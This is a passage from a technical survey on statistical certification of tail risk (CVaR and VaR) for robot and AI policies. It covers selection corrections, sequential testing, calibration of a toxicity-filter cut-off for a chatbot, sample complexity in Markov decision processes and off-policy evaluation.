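With ten times as many candidates, each needs only about 2,300 more trials, because the count depends on the logarithm of M/delta. Other methods whose counts are proportional to ln(1/delta) scale the same way. For example, the full-stake bet needs about 24,600 trials to certify Policy A with 100 candidates, up from 9,700 with one.

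The total can still be large, since testing a hundred controllers with 7,598 trials each takes about 760,000 trials. If the candidates are cut-offs for a filter, however, the tester can often score them all on one recorded batch, which needs only 7,598 trials.

When each of the M candidates has its own independent batch, the Šidák correction allows an error probability of 1 − (1 − delta)^(1/M) per candidate, slightly larger than Bonferroni's delta/M. With 100 candidates, this saves 26 trials each. Vincent and colleagues point out that the Šidák correction doesn't apply if the candidates share the same simulated conditions, so the tester then has to use Bonferroni.

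### The Shadow Hand experiment

Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand that had to turn an egg to a target position. A planner produced 20 fixed sequences of movements for an egg of standard density and friction. The researchers ran each sequence 30 times on eggs of random density and friction, computed an upper bound on its VaR, and kept the sequence with the lowest bound. The tail fraction was 0.3 and delta was 0.2.

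They repeated the selection 500 times with fresh runs. Without the correction, the bound fell below the chosen sequence's true VaR more than 20 percent of the time, while the corrected bound met the required confidence. According to their formulas, the correction lowers the error probability for each sequence from 0.2 to 0.011 and moves the bound from the seventh-largest of the 30 costs to the fourth-largest.

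The experiment concerns VaR and a mild tail, so it doesn't show how loose a corrected CVaR bound would be at alpha = 0.01. But a correction is needed whichever risk measure is used. Vincent and colleagues note that earlier robotics papers chose the least risky controller from a set without correcting for that choice.

### Fresh trials for the winner

Choosing the policy with one batch of trials and certifying it with another often takes fewer trials than using the same batch for both. The new trials had no influence on the choice, so 2,995 clean ones are enough however many candidates there were. The company could screen its 100 controllers with 1,000 trials each and then run 2,995 more on the best one, for about 103,000 trials in total instead of 760,000. The screening needs no guarantee of its own, because poor screening only makes the chosen controller more likely to fail the final test.

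If the winner fails its final test, testing the runner-up gives the company a second chance to certify a bad policy, even with fresh trials. The error probabilities of all the attempts must therefore total no more than delta. A company that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can give attempt k an error probability of delta/(k × (k + 1)), since these add up to delta. The first attempt then requires 3,688 clean trials and the tenth requires 7,693.

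The same issue arises when a system keeps learning. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes an algorithm whose probability of returning a policy below a chosen performance level is at most delta, and an incremental version that runs it repeatedly. If each of 20 independent rounds has a 5 percent chance of returning such a policy, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent.

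The final trials also have to be new in every respect that matters. Suppose a developer trains a robot in 50 simulated warehouses and then runs 3,000 new episodes in the same 50. The policy may have adapted to those floor plans, and the new episodes don't measure how well it performs in other warehouses. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for unseen environments from the same distribution as the training environments.

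Reusing one test batch is sometimes safe. Suppose an outside tester keeps a batch of 7,598 scenarios secret and tells the developers only whether each version passed. Until a version passes, every answer is "fail", so the batch doesn't influence which versions they submit. Testing each version at delta/100 then keeps the total error probability within delta for up to 100 versions. If the developers also learn which scenarios caused the failures, they can train on those scenarios, and the correction is no longer valid.

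### Testing in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting, the hypothesis is that its risk is over the limit. The p-value is the smallest error probability at which the data would certify the setting. In the standard case, n clean trials give a p-value of 0.999^n.

If the candidates have a natural order, the tester doesn't have to divide delta. Suppose the company is choosing a top speed for its robot from ten options. It tests them from slowest to fastest, each with the full delta of 0.05, and stops at the first one that fails. It can use any speed that passed. Each speed takes 2,995 clean trials instead of the 5,296 that Bonferroni requires.

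This is valid because a false certificate requires an error on one particular speed, the first in the order whose true CVaR is over the limit. The procedure stops at the first speed it can't certify, so the company can't certify a later over-limit speed without first certifying this one. The probability of wrongly certifying this speed is at most delta. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses the same stopping rule in all its algorithms.

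The guarantee holds even if risk doesn't rise with speed. But if a very slow robot is dangerous because it blocks the aisles, the test may stop at the first speed and certify nothing. The tester can instead start at several points in the order and give each an equal share of delta. The order must not depend on the test data, but the tester can learn a good one from separate data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-order testing certified far more settings than Bonferroni in their experiments. Their experiments and p-values concern average losses, but the theorem holds for any valid p-value. Their p-values can also be used directly with the fixed-threshold method, because it turns a limit on CVaR into a limit on the average excess over a threshold.

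### Bounds for a whole class of policies

Training usually searches through far more policies than anyone could list and test. A uniform bound holds for every policy in a class at once, so it stays valid however the developers used the data to choose among them. For a finite class, the correction for M candidates already gives such a bound. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. In the standard case, certifying whichever setting had no failures would take about 22 billion trials. Sharper measures of a class's complexity can reduce this number, but for a modest list of candidates, Vincent and colleagues expect that correcting separate bounds can give tighter guarantees.

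PAC-Bayes bounds are looser the more the data changed the choice of policy. Before seeing the data, the tester fixes a prior, which is a probability distribution over policies. Training then produces a new distribution, the posterior. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is zero if the two are the same. If the posterior puts all its probability on one of 100 policies that were equally likely under the prior, the KL divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6.

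Mhammedi and colleagues give such a bound for CVaR. When the observed losses are all zero, it reduces to

5.4 × (KL + ln(N/delta))/(n × alpha),

where N is log2(n/alpha) rounded up. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2 × delta, so the standard case needs delta = 0.025 in the formula. A clean record then takes about 36,600 trials even if KL is zero, and each extra unit of KL adds about 5,400. Settling on one of 100 policies takes about 61,700 trials, compared with 7,598 for Bonferroni on a shared batch. With a KL of 1,000, the number is about 5.4 million.

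The PAC-Bayes bound is also easy to misapply, because it covers the average CVaR of the policies in the posterior. Suppose 1 percent of those policies always fail, with loss 1, and the rest never do. Their average CVaR is 0.01, well below the limit. But if the robot draws a new policy from the posterior for each run, it fails in 1 percent of runs, and its CVaR at alpha = 0.01 is 1. If it draws one policy and keeps it, it has a 1 percent chance of always failing. For a single trained policy, testing on held-out trials takes less data and gives a result that is easier to interpret. PAC-Bayes may still be useful when every record must be used for both training and testing.

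### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester can also misuse the results by using them to decide when to stop. In the earlier example, a second attempt after one failure raised the chance of passing a policy right at the limit from 5 to 7.6 percent. If the tester recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound after every trial and certifies the policy as soon as the bound reaches the limit, that chance grows to about 12 percent by trial 9,150. If the tester never gives up, the policy is certain to pass eventually.

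A confidence sequence lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop for any reason without losing the guarantee. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a sequence of sets, one for each number of trials, such that, with probability at least 1 − delta, every set contains the true value.

Stitching builds a confidence sequence by dividing the trials into periods, each twice as long as the one before, and giving each period a share of delta. Another method runs a betting test against every possible value of the risk and keeps the values for which the capital has not yet reached 1/delta. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) constructs confidence sequences from sequential tests in this second way.

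Suppose a tester uses the half-stake betting test, in which each failure roughly halves the capital. The tester certifies a pass-or-fail policy if the capital reaches 20, as before, but gives up if it falls to 0.1. Giving up early avoids wasting trials on bad policies and can't create a false certificate.

The next table compares this test with the fixed test, which runs 25,500 trials and permits 17 failures. The fixed test can also stop early and reject the policy at the 18th failure. In both tests, a policy that fails at half the permitted rate has at least about a 90 percent chance of passing.

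| True failure rate | Average trials, betting test | Average trials, fixed test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6,000 | 25,500 |
| 0.01% | 7,000 | 25,500 |
| 0.05% | 17,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% (the limit) | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 400 | 1,800 |

The savings are greatest when the policy is clearly good or clearly bad. Policies that fail in about 0.07 percent of runs need the most trials, about 23,000 on average, and some tests need well over 25,500.

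Sequential tests also work well with the methods for several candidates. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes always-valid p-values, which remain valid at any stopping time. A company testing speeds in a fixed order could use these to stop each test as soon as the result is clear. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses confidence sequences to compare several configurations and stop once the best one can be distinguished from the rest.

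### Tuning a language model's filter

Chatbot developers face the same selection problem when they set a filter's cut-off. A machine can score every response for toxicity, but its scores may disagree with human judgement. The developers want the most permissive cut-off that keeps the worst human-rated outcomes within a limit. Chen and colleagues choose this cut-off with a method they call conformal distortion risk control.

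1. For each prompt in a calibration set, sample many responses from the language model. Drop those of poor quality and near-duplicates.
2. Score the remaining responses with the machine and collect human ratings for all of them.
3. For each possible cut-off, keep the responses whose machine score is below it. The prompt's loss is the worst human rating among those kept, or zero if there are none, in which case the model declines to answer.
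4. Compute an upper bound on the CVaR of these losses for each cut-off.
5. Choose the highest cut-off for which the bound, and the bound for every lower cut-off, is within the limit.

Using the worst rating in step 3 makes the loss cautious, since users see only one response. It also makes the guarantee hold however that response is picked from those that pass.

Raising the cut-off can only add responses, so it never lowers the loss. The true CVaR therefore crosses the limit at a single cut-off, and the method can choose a cut-off that is too high only if the bound at that crossing point is wrong. Chen and colleagues use this to show that the method needs no correction for trying many cut-offs. On a grid of cut-offs, step 5 is also fixed-order testing, starting with the strictest cut-off.

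Chen and colleagues suggest that, after calibration, the system sample responses until one scores below the cut-off. If a fifth of the responses to a prompt pass, this takes five samples on average. But during calibration, a prompt was counted as harmless if none of its limited set of candidates passed. A system that keeps sampling would eventually answer some of those prompts, so the guarantee strictly holds only if the system declines to answer after the same number of attempts as in calibration and drops responses by the same rules.

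The experiments used 10,000 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, with 40 responses to each from LLaMA 2 7B, an open language model released in 2023. Chen and colleagues kept at most 32 responses per prompt, calibrated on 60 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest. They set delta at 0.05, used tail fractions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and tried CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35. Human ratings for this many responses would have been expensive, so they used scores from Detoxify, an existing toxicity model, in place of human ratings. The machine ratings came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data, whose rank correlations with the original ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

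The three bounds compared in step 4 were the plug-in estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, the DKW band and the Berk–Jones band. All three kept the average CVaR on the test prompts within the limit. The standard-error version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest samples per answer, followed by Berk–Jones and then DKW. The advantage of the standard-error version grew as the tail became thinner. A machine score that agreed better with the "human" ratings also reduced the number of samples needed.

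Much of the gap comes from the formulas. With 6,000 calibration prompts, a tail fraction of 0.1 and a loss ceiling of 1, the DKW bound is 0.175 even if every loss is zero, which is above the strictest limit. A crude version of the Berk–Jones bound is about 0.02 in the same case.

The standard-error version is also less conservative because its guarantee is only asymptotic, and the experiments are too small to show whether its error rate is 5 percent at 6,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues repeated them 15 times with this bound, but even a method with a 10 percent error rate would make no errors in 15 independent repetitions about a fifth of the time. The tail was also fairly large, with at least 600 calibration prompts.

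Developers who want a finite-sample guarantee can keep the other steps and use a finite-sample bound in step 4. In the standard case, that takes at least 2,995 prompts. With up to 32 responses per prompt, raters might have to read up to about 96,000 responses.

### A guarantee that holds on average

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) controls CVaR without a delta. Its method also tunes a single setting and assumes that each trial's loss moves in one direction as the setting changes. The tester fixes a threshold t in advance and replaces each loss X by t + (X − t)+/alpha, whose mean is never below CVaR. For each setting, the tester averages these values over the n calibration trials plus one imaginary trial with its loss at the ceiling. The method picks the boldest setting whose average is within the limit.

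In the standard case with t = 0, the imaginary trial contributes 1/0.01, or 100. A clean record therefore passes when 100/(n + 1) is at most 0.1, which takes 999 trials. For a single policy fixed in advance, 999 clean trials would support the limit with only 63 percent confidence.

The number is lower because the guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. Suppose 10 percent of calibration sets lead to a setting that fails in 1 percent of runs, with loss 1, and the rest lead to a setting that never fails. Then 0.1 percent of all runs fail, so the CVaR across all calibration sets and runs is 0.1 and the guarantee holds. But one tester in ten would be using a setting with a CVaR of 1. Yeh and colleagues call their bound "certain" to distinguish it from high-probability bounds, but it doesn't guarantee a limit for the particular calibration set that a tester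 has drawn. It may suit an operator who recalibrates often and cares about the total loss over many calibrations, but it is less suitable for certifying one robot.

Yeh and colleagues also include this calibration step in training. They split each small batch of training data in two, use one half to choose the setting and the other to measure performance at that setting, and adjust the model to improve that performance. After training, they calibrate again on fresh data because the model has adapted to the old data.

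Yeh and colleagues tried this on a battery that buys and sells electricity according to a neural network's price forecasts. The setting scales all trades down by a common factor, and the loss is the money lost. Across tail fractions of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and three limits, the method improved the average trading objective by 7.2 to 22.6 percent compared with calibrating an ordinary forecasting model, and CVaR stayed within the limit. However, they took their loss ceiling from the largest losses in the training and validation data. If a price spike caused a loss above that ceiling, the guarantee would no longer apply.

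## How much data does it take to learn a low-risk policy instead of checking one?

Checking a fixed policy requires only a list of its losses, so the size of its environment doesn't affect the number of trials needed. A learner has to compare the policy with alternatives, so it also needs data on actions that the policy never takes. If a warehouse has 100 locations and four possible moves at each, there are 400 combinations of location and move, and the learner needs data on each one to distinguish a safe shortcut from a blind corner.

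The usual model for this problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, a system in one of S states takes one of A actions, incurs a loss, and moves to a random next state whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A run either ends after H steps or goes on indefinitely. If it goes on indefinitely, each step's loss counts gamma times as much as the previous step's, where gamma is a discount factor below 1, and the run's effective length is about 1/(1 − gamma) steps.

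Once someone fixes the policy, an MDP becomes a Markov cost process, which moves between states and incurs costs with no choices left to make. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* estimates the CVaR of the discounted total cost by restarting the process at regular intervals and treating each stretch as one trial. With gamma = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, the total can reach 10, and everything after step 50 adds at most about 0.05. The bound on the estimation error doesn't contain the number of states. The lower bound, of order 1/e² samples for an error of e, holds even for a process with a single state and normally distributed costs, so it comes entirely from noise. (The two bounds match in e but not in alpha. For separate trials with bounded losses, the rate B/√(n × alpha) gives the right power.)

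### Static and iterated CVaR

Static CVaR, the measure used so far, is the CVaR of a run's total loss. Iterated CVaR applies CVaR again at every step, so a state's risk is its immediate loss plus gamma times the CVaR of the next state's risk.

The two can be very different. Suppose a robot ends its first step in a busy aisle in 1 percent of runs, and 1 percent of those runs then end in a collision with loss 1. There is no other loss and no discounting. One run in 10,000 ends in a collision, so at alpha = 0.01 the static CVaR is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.1.

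The iterated CVaR is computed backwards. The worst 1 percent of outcomes from the busy aisle are all collisions, so the risk there is 1. The worst 1 percent of next states from the start are all the busy aisle, so the risk at the start is also 1.

In the reweighting form, the opponent can multiply probabilities by up to 100 at each step, and therefore by up to 10,000 over two steps. Caution compounds in this way with every further step. (Iterated CVaR isn't always the higher of the two, though. Suppose half of all runs pass through a room where 0.5 percent of them end in a collision, and the other half have a certain loss of 0.49. The static CVaR is then about 0.62 and the iterated CVaR is 0.5. A limit on one doesn't strictly imply the same limit on the other.)

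Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that a static objective may let the system enter catastrophic states if the risk of the whole run stays acceptable, whereas an iterated objective steers it away from them at every step. Avoiding these states at every step may be prudent or excessive, depending on the application.

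The choice also affects the best policy, which depends only on the current state for iterated CVaR but also on the loss so far for static CVaR. In the minimization form with the threshold x at 0.1, a delay that adds 0.05 to the loss adds nothing to the excess if the run has no loss so far, but adds 0.05 if the run has already lost 0.1. Learners therefore treat the running loss as part of the state. This makes planning slower but needs little extra data, because the system can calculate its own running loss.

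### Learning a policy with low static CVaR

Wang and colleagues extend their regret bounds from a single repeated choice to an MDP. They scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, so the main terms don't depend on the horizon H. Over K episodes, the unavoidable regret is of order √(S × A × K/alpha). The hardest MDPs in the proof give a reward only at the last step, which makes them equivalent to choosing from one very long list of options.

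The learner estimates the transition probabilities from counts and gives each rarely tried action a bonus that makes it look better than the data suggest. It plans as if the bonuses were real, then runs the resulting policy for one episode. The bonuses keep it trying actions until it has enough evidence against them. Its regret is at most of order √(S × A × K)/alpha, which is smaller than the previous best bound by a factor of S × √H.

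For alpha = 0.01, that is still ten times the lower bound. The gap closes if every policy's total reward varies continuously, with a density that never falls below some positive number. The proof uses this assumption to control the variance of the shortfall. At the true VaR, that variance is at most of order alpha, but the learner has to guess the threshold, and without the assumption a bad guess can look almost as good as the right one. The proof then has to allow for a variance of order 1. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a better argument could avoid this. Learned policies often have pass-or-fail losses, which don't vary continuously, so the weaker bound usually applies.

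A learner with low regret can also supply a single good policy if we pick one of the K policies it used at random and keep it. Picking a new one for every run could give a higher CVaR, as with PAC-Bayes. The chosen policy's average excess CVaR is the regret divided by K. Reducing this average to e takes on the order of S × A/(alpha × e²) episodes in the continuous case and S × A/(alpha² × e²) in general.

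Some learners don't have to explore because they have a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. Chávez and Li (2026) study static risk measures in this setting in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, with losses between 0 and 1 at each step. Their bounds depend on L, the largest factor by which the risk formula can magnify a change in the total loss.

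| Setting | Samples to evaluate a policy | Samples to find a good one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDP | S × A × H³ × L²/e² | S × A × H⁴ × L²/e² |
| Stochastic optimal control | H⁴ × L²/e² | H⁵ × L²/e² |

In the minimization form of CVaR, L is 1/alpha, so all four counts grow like 1/alpha². The first count includes S × A even though it concerns a single policy, because the method builds a model of every transition before it evaluates the policy. Running the policy instead takes on the order of H³/(alpha × e²) steps, whatever S and A are.

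In stochastic optimal control, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on S or A, because the equations of motion are known and only the disturbances have to be learned. If a drone's designers know how it responds to wind, they can use one recorded gust to work out what would have happened at every position and under every command. The gust is therefore a sample for all states and actions at once.

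### Learning a policy with low iterated CVaR

Deng and colleagues also assume a generative model. Their method draws the same number of next states for every state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the policy with the best iterated CVaR in that model. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it comes within e of the best policy after at most about

S × A/((1 − gamma)⁴ × alpha² × e²) samples,

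while the lower bound for any method is of order

(1 − gamma × alpha) × S × A/((1 − gamma)⁴ × alpha × e²).

For a small alpha, the bounds differ by a factor of 1/alpha. They agree when alpha is at least gamma, and the number of samples needed is then the same as for the mean. With gamma = 0.9, however, this means averaging over at least 90 percent of outcomes.

Iterated CVaR can be far harder to learn without a simulator that can start anywhere. Deng and colleagues list an earlier lower bound by Du and others for learners that must begin every run at the start. It grows like 1/alpha^(H − 1), which is 10^18 for ten steps and alpha = 0.01. The bound grows so fast because iterated CVaR can give full weight to states that the learner rarely reaches. Only one run in 100 reaches the busy aisle, and only one in 100^k reaches the end of a chain of k such steps.

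Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, cover a wider family of risk measures. For a random reward X, an optimized certainty equivalent is the highest value over y of y + E[u(X − y)], where the utility function u describes how much gains and shortfalls matter. CVaR is the case in which u ignores gains and multiplies shortfalls by 1/alpha. Applied to iterated CVaR, their general bound is

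S × A/((1 − gamma)⁶ × alpha² × e²),

so its generality costs an extra factor of 100 when gamma is 0.9.

They also show that, except in cases that reduce to the mean, no number of samples is enough if u can be minus infinity. This rules out learning to optimize the worst possible outcome, because a bad enough outcome can be too rare to appear in any given number of samples. Deng and colleagues give a finite count for that objective, of order S × A/p, but only when every possible next state has probability at least p. If p is 0.001 and there are 400 combinations of state and action, about 9,000 samples of each are enough to find the worst next state for all of them with 95 percent confidence.

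### Is the cost 1/alpha or 1/alpha²?

Mortensen and Talebi claim a lower bound of order S × A/((1 − gamma)² × alpha² × e²) for small e, and conclude that 1/alpha² is the correct dependence on alpha for iterated CVaR. That dependence is hard to reconcile with the rate for estimating a single CVaR.

With n samples of the next state for each state and action, the plug-in estimate of the CVaR over next states has an error of about 1/((1 − gamma) × √(n × alpha)), since the values of those states range up to 1/(1 − gamma). Discounting limits the total error over a whole run to 1/(1 − gamma) times this. Ignoring constants and logarithms, S × A/((1 − gamma)⁴ × alpha × e²) samples are therefore enough to learn the best achievable value from every state to within e. A lemma in the same paper implies that finding a policy from these values takes at most 1/(1 − gamma)² times as many samples.

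This count grows only like 1/alpha, so for a fixed gamma and a small enough alpha it falls below the claimed minimum, unless the constants in that minimum also depend on alpha. The correct power of 1/alpha is therefore probably one when the horizon is fixed, and the known methods may need less data than their published bounds.

### Certifying every policy from the same samples

A chance constraint requires the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget d to be at most alpha, which is the same as a limit of d on VaR. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) use one set of samples both to learn a policy and to certify that it meets such a constraint.

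The learner first builds a confidence set for the next-state probabilities of each state and action. It then works backwards from the end of the run, assuming the worst probabilities in these sets at each state and remaining budget. This gives an upper bound on the chance of going over budget. Because the confidence sets describe the environment rather than a particular policy, the bounds hold for all policies at once if the sets contain the true probabilities. The learner can therefore pick any policy whose bound is low enough, without correcting for the number of candidates.

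The count is of order

S × A × (1/((1 − gamma)³ × e²) + 1/((1 − gamma) × rho²)),

and Lu and Yi prove a lower bound that matches it up to logarithms. Here e is the permitted loss of reward compared with the best policy that meets the constraint with a margin of rho to spare. Safety can be the expensive part. If the permitted probability is 1 percent and rho is half of that, the second term is 400,000 samples per state and action when gamma is 0.9. The method also assumes a known limit on the number of possible next states and a planner that can solve a difficult optimization problem.

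### Learning and checking compared

The warehouse example has 100 locations and four moves, with alpha = 0.01 and gamma = 0.9. If the permitted error e is a tenth of the highest possible total, then e is 0.1 when totals are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1 in the iterated bounds, where totals can reach 10.

| Task | Count, ignoring constants and logarithms |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate the static CVaR of one policy | 10,000 runs |
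| Learn for static CVaR, lower bound | 4 million runs |
| Learn for static CVaR, general upper bound | 400 million runs |
| Learn for iterated CVaR, lower bound of Deng and colleagues | 400 million single steps |
| Learn for iterated CVaR, upper bound of Deng and colleagues | 40 billion single steps |
| Learn for iterated CVaR, upper bound of Mortensen and Talebi | 4 trillion single steps |

The count in the second row is S × A, or 400, times the count in the first. The final check on fresh runs doesn't need more data as a result.

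The numbers in the table are worst-case orders, not test budgets. Wang and colleagues state the constant in their lower bound, and including it reduces the 4 million runs to about 700, so their proof rules out an average excess below 0.1 only for learners with fewer runs than that. The upper bounds cover the hardest environment of a given size, and a real warehouse may be much easier.

All the bounds that contain S also assume the learner can list the states and collect data on each. For a robot that steers by camera, every distinct image would be a state, and S would be too large for the bounds to be useful. Wang and colleagues expect their techniques to extend to MDPs whose transitions are linear in known features, but consider richer models an open challenge.

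## Can records from a different policy replace new trials?

Suppose a hospital has a new policy for choosing drug doses. Trying it on thousands of patients just to measure its tail risk would be unethical, but the hospital has years of records from the policy it uses now. Off-policy evaluation uses records from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Recommendation services do this too, with logs of what they showed their users.

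The old policy chooses actions at different rates than the new one would, so its records come from the wrong distribution. The basic remedy is to weight each record.

### The weight of an episode

The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state and, for each step, the policy's probability of the action taken and the environment's probability of what happens next. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, so everything else cancels when we divide. The importance weight of an episode is therefore

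w = the product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken)/(old policy's probability of that action).

The hospital can compute this without knowing how patients respond to the drug.

In an invented example, each patient receives two doses. The old policy makes each dose high with probability 0.2, and the new policy with probability 0.4. A high dose multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a low dose multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Two low doses lead to a slow recovery, with loss 0.05. Two high doses cause a serious complication, with loss 1, in 1 percent of patients.

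| Doses and outcome | Loss | Probability, old policy | Weight | Probability, new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two low, slow recovery | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.5625 | 0.36 |
| One of each | 0 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Two high, no complication | 0 | 0.0396 | 4 | 0.1584 |
| Two high, complication | 1 | 0.0004 | 4 | 0.0016 |

Multiplying each old probability by its weight gives the new probability. At alpha = 0.01, the old policy has a CVaR of 0.088, within the limit of 0.1, while the new policy has a CVaR of 0.202. In 100,000 old records we would expect 40 complications. Each has a weight of 4, which gives the new policy's rate of 160 in 100,000.

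### From weights to a bound on CVaR

Multiplying the losses by the weights, the traditional approach, recovers only the mean. A complication with weight 4 would become a loss of 4, which no patient can have, so the CVaR of the weighted losses is meaningless. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, weight the counts instead. Their estimate of the new policy's CDF at x is

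(1/n) × the sum of the weights of all records with a loss of at most x.

This estimate is unbiased at every x. The tester can compute any risk measure from the whole distribution, including the mean, VaR and CVaR.

The DKW inequality doesn't directly give a confidence band here, because the steps of the weighted CDF have unequal heights that needn't add up to 1, and the records may come from several old policies. Chandak and colleagues build a band in three steps.

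1. Choose a few loss values as key points, using 5 percent of the records to find good positions.
2. At each key point x, replace each record by its weight if its loss is at most x and by zero otherwise. The mean of these numbers is the true CDF at x, so any confidence interval for a mean gives one for the CDF. The key points share delta between them.
3. Fill the gaps pessimistically and compute the CVaR of the result, as with the Berk–Jones band.

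As with that band, a single delta covers every risk measure that the tester reads off.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, a simulated recommender and a grid world in which the policy sees only part of the state. The guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with those from an earlier method designed for the mean alone, and the bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that a specialised method did. They ran the specialised methods at delta/4 because the comparison covered four measures, which made those methods' bounds slightly looser than they would be for a tester who wants only one measure. Bounds on CVaR and variance took more records to tighten than bounds on the median. The settings were fairly mild. In the recommender, the old policy followed the new one half the time and chose at random otherwise, so no single decision could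 have a ratio above 2.

Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, studied problems with one decision per record, such as choosing a treatment after seeing a patient's test results. They proved that the largest error in the weighted CDF is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

√(E[w²]/n) + w_max/n,

where E[w²] is the mean squared weight under the old policy and w_max is the largest possible weight. They also worked out how much each risk measure can magnify an error in the CDF. The factor is B for the mean, 3B² for the variance and B/alpha for CVaR. VaR has no such factor, because a tiny change in the CDF can move a quantile a long way.

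At alpha = 0.01, a CDF error of 0.001 can therefore become a CVaR error of 0.1. Keeping the CDF error to 0.001 takes about a million times E[w²] records, ignoring constants. The DKW bound has the same weakness, but without the factor of E[w²], which comes from the weights.

For a single limit chosen in advance, there is a cheaper route. The minimization form of CVaR contains only a mean, so for any threshold x fixed beforehand,

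CVaR of the new policy ≤ x + E[w × (X − x)+]/alpha,

where E is now an average over the old policy's episodes. If the largest weight is known, dividing the weighted excess by w_max × (B − x) gives a number between 0 and 1, and the fixed-threshold methods for fresh trials apply unchanged. In the dosing example the largest weight is 4. If every recorded loss were zero, 11,982 records would certify the limit of 0.1, four times the 2,995 fresh trials. No valid method could always certify a clean log with fewer, since the failures might all lie among the patients with two high doses, whom the old policy produces a quarter as often.

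### What long episodes cost

It takes about W weighted records to replace one fresh trial, where W is the average weight of the new policy's failed episodes. If the new policy fails with a small probability p, the variance of the estimated failure rate is about p/n with n fresh trials and about p × W/n with n weighted records.

If failures are independent of the weights, W equals E[w²]. If the mean squared ratio is the same at every step and in every state, E[w²] is that mean raised to the power of the number of steps. The mean squared ratio is 1.25 for each dose, so for two doses E[w²] is 1.25² ≈ 1.56.

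| Steps per episode | 1.01 per step | 1.1 per step | 1.25 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 117 | 70,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 13,800 | 4.9 billion |

Fairly similar policies can produce a value of 1.1. This happens if the old policy chooses equally between two actions and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.66. After 100 steps, ten million records are equivalent to about 725 new trials, of which about seven fall in the worst 1 percent. Replacing the 2,995 trials of the standard case would take about 41 million records.

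The problem may not be visible in the log. A typical record in this example contains 50 of each action and has a weight of about 0.005. A record with 65 of the preferred action has a weight of about 95, but the old policy takes that action 65 or more times in fewer than one episode in 500. The episodes that contribute most to E[w²] contain about 79 preferred actions, and the old policy reaches that number in about two episodes per billion. An effective sample size estimated from the observed weights will therefore almost always be much too large.

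A deterministic new policy is even harder to evaluate, because a record gets zero weight if it contains a single action the new policy would never take. If the old policy has a 90 percent chance of choosing the new policy's action at each step, only about one in 38,000 records has a nonzero weight after 100 steps.

(W can also be below 1, if the old policy already fails in the same ways more often than the new one would. The records are then worth more than fresh trials, which is the idea behind importance sampling by design.)

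*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* extends the error bound to whole episodes. It also proves that, for large n, no method can estimate the CDF with a worst-case error below the order of √(E[w²]/n). Weighting already achieves this order, so a better estimator could reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

The paper also states a lower bound for CVaR of order (B/alpha) × √(E[w²]/n), which can't hold for every pair of policies. If the two policies are identical, all weights are 1 and the plug-in estimate has an error of only about B/√(n × alpha), ten times smaller at alpha = 0.01. The proof keeps both policies fixed and compares two possible environments, whose failure rates are near alpha and differ by e. It assumes that each record provides evidence of at most 4e² for telling the environments apart. At alpha = 0.01 the evidence is about 50e². Correcting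 this step gives

B × √(E[w²]/(n × alpha)),

which agrees with the known rate for fresh trials. Setting it to 0.1 in the 100-step example gives about 138 million records.

The corrected formula also needs care, because both lower bounds require n to be at least of order w_max²/E[w²], which is about 5 × 10^19 records in the 100-step example. For smaller logs, the proof for the CDF gives a different limit, which is the new policy's probability of the episodes that the log barely covers plus the sampling error from the rest.

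### Adding a model

A model of the environment can predict what the new policy would do without reweighting the logged data. Its predictions vary little from one log to another, but they may be wrong by an unknown amount, especially for actions that are rare in the log. A model alone therefore gives an estimate without a guarantee.

The doubly robust estimator uses the records to correct the model. For a single decision, it estimates the probability of a loss above x by averaging, over all records,

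model's prediction for the new policy + w × (1 if the loss was above x, otherwise 0, minus the model's prediction for the action taken).

If the old policy's probabilities are known, the correction removes the model's error on average, so the estimate is unbiased even with a bad model. With a good model, the weights magnify only small differences. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* applies the same correction at every step of an episode, working backwards from the end.

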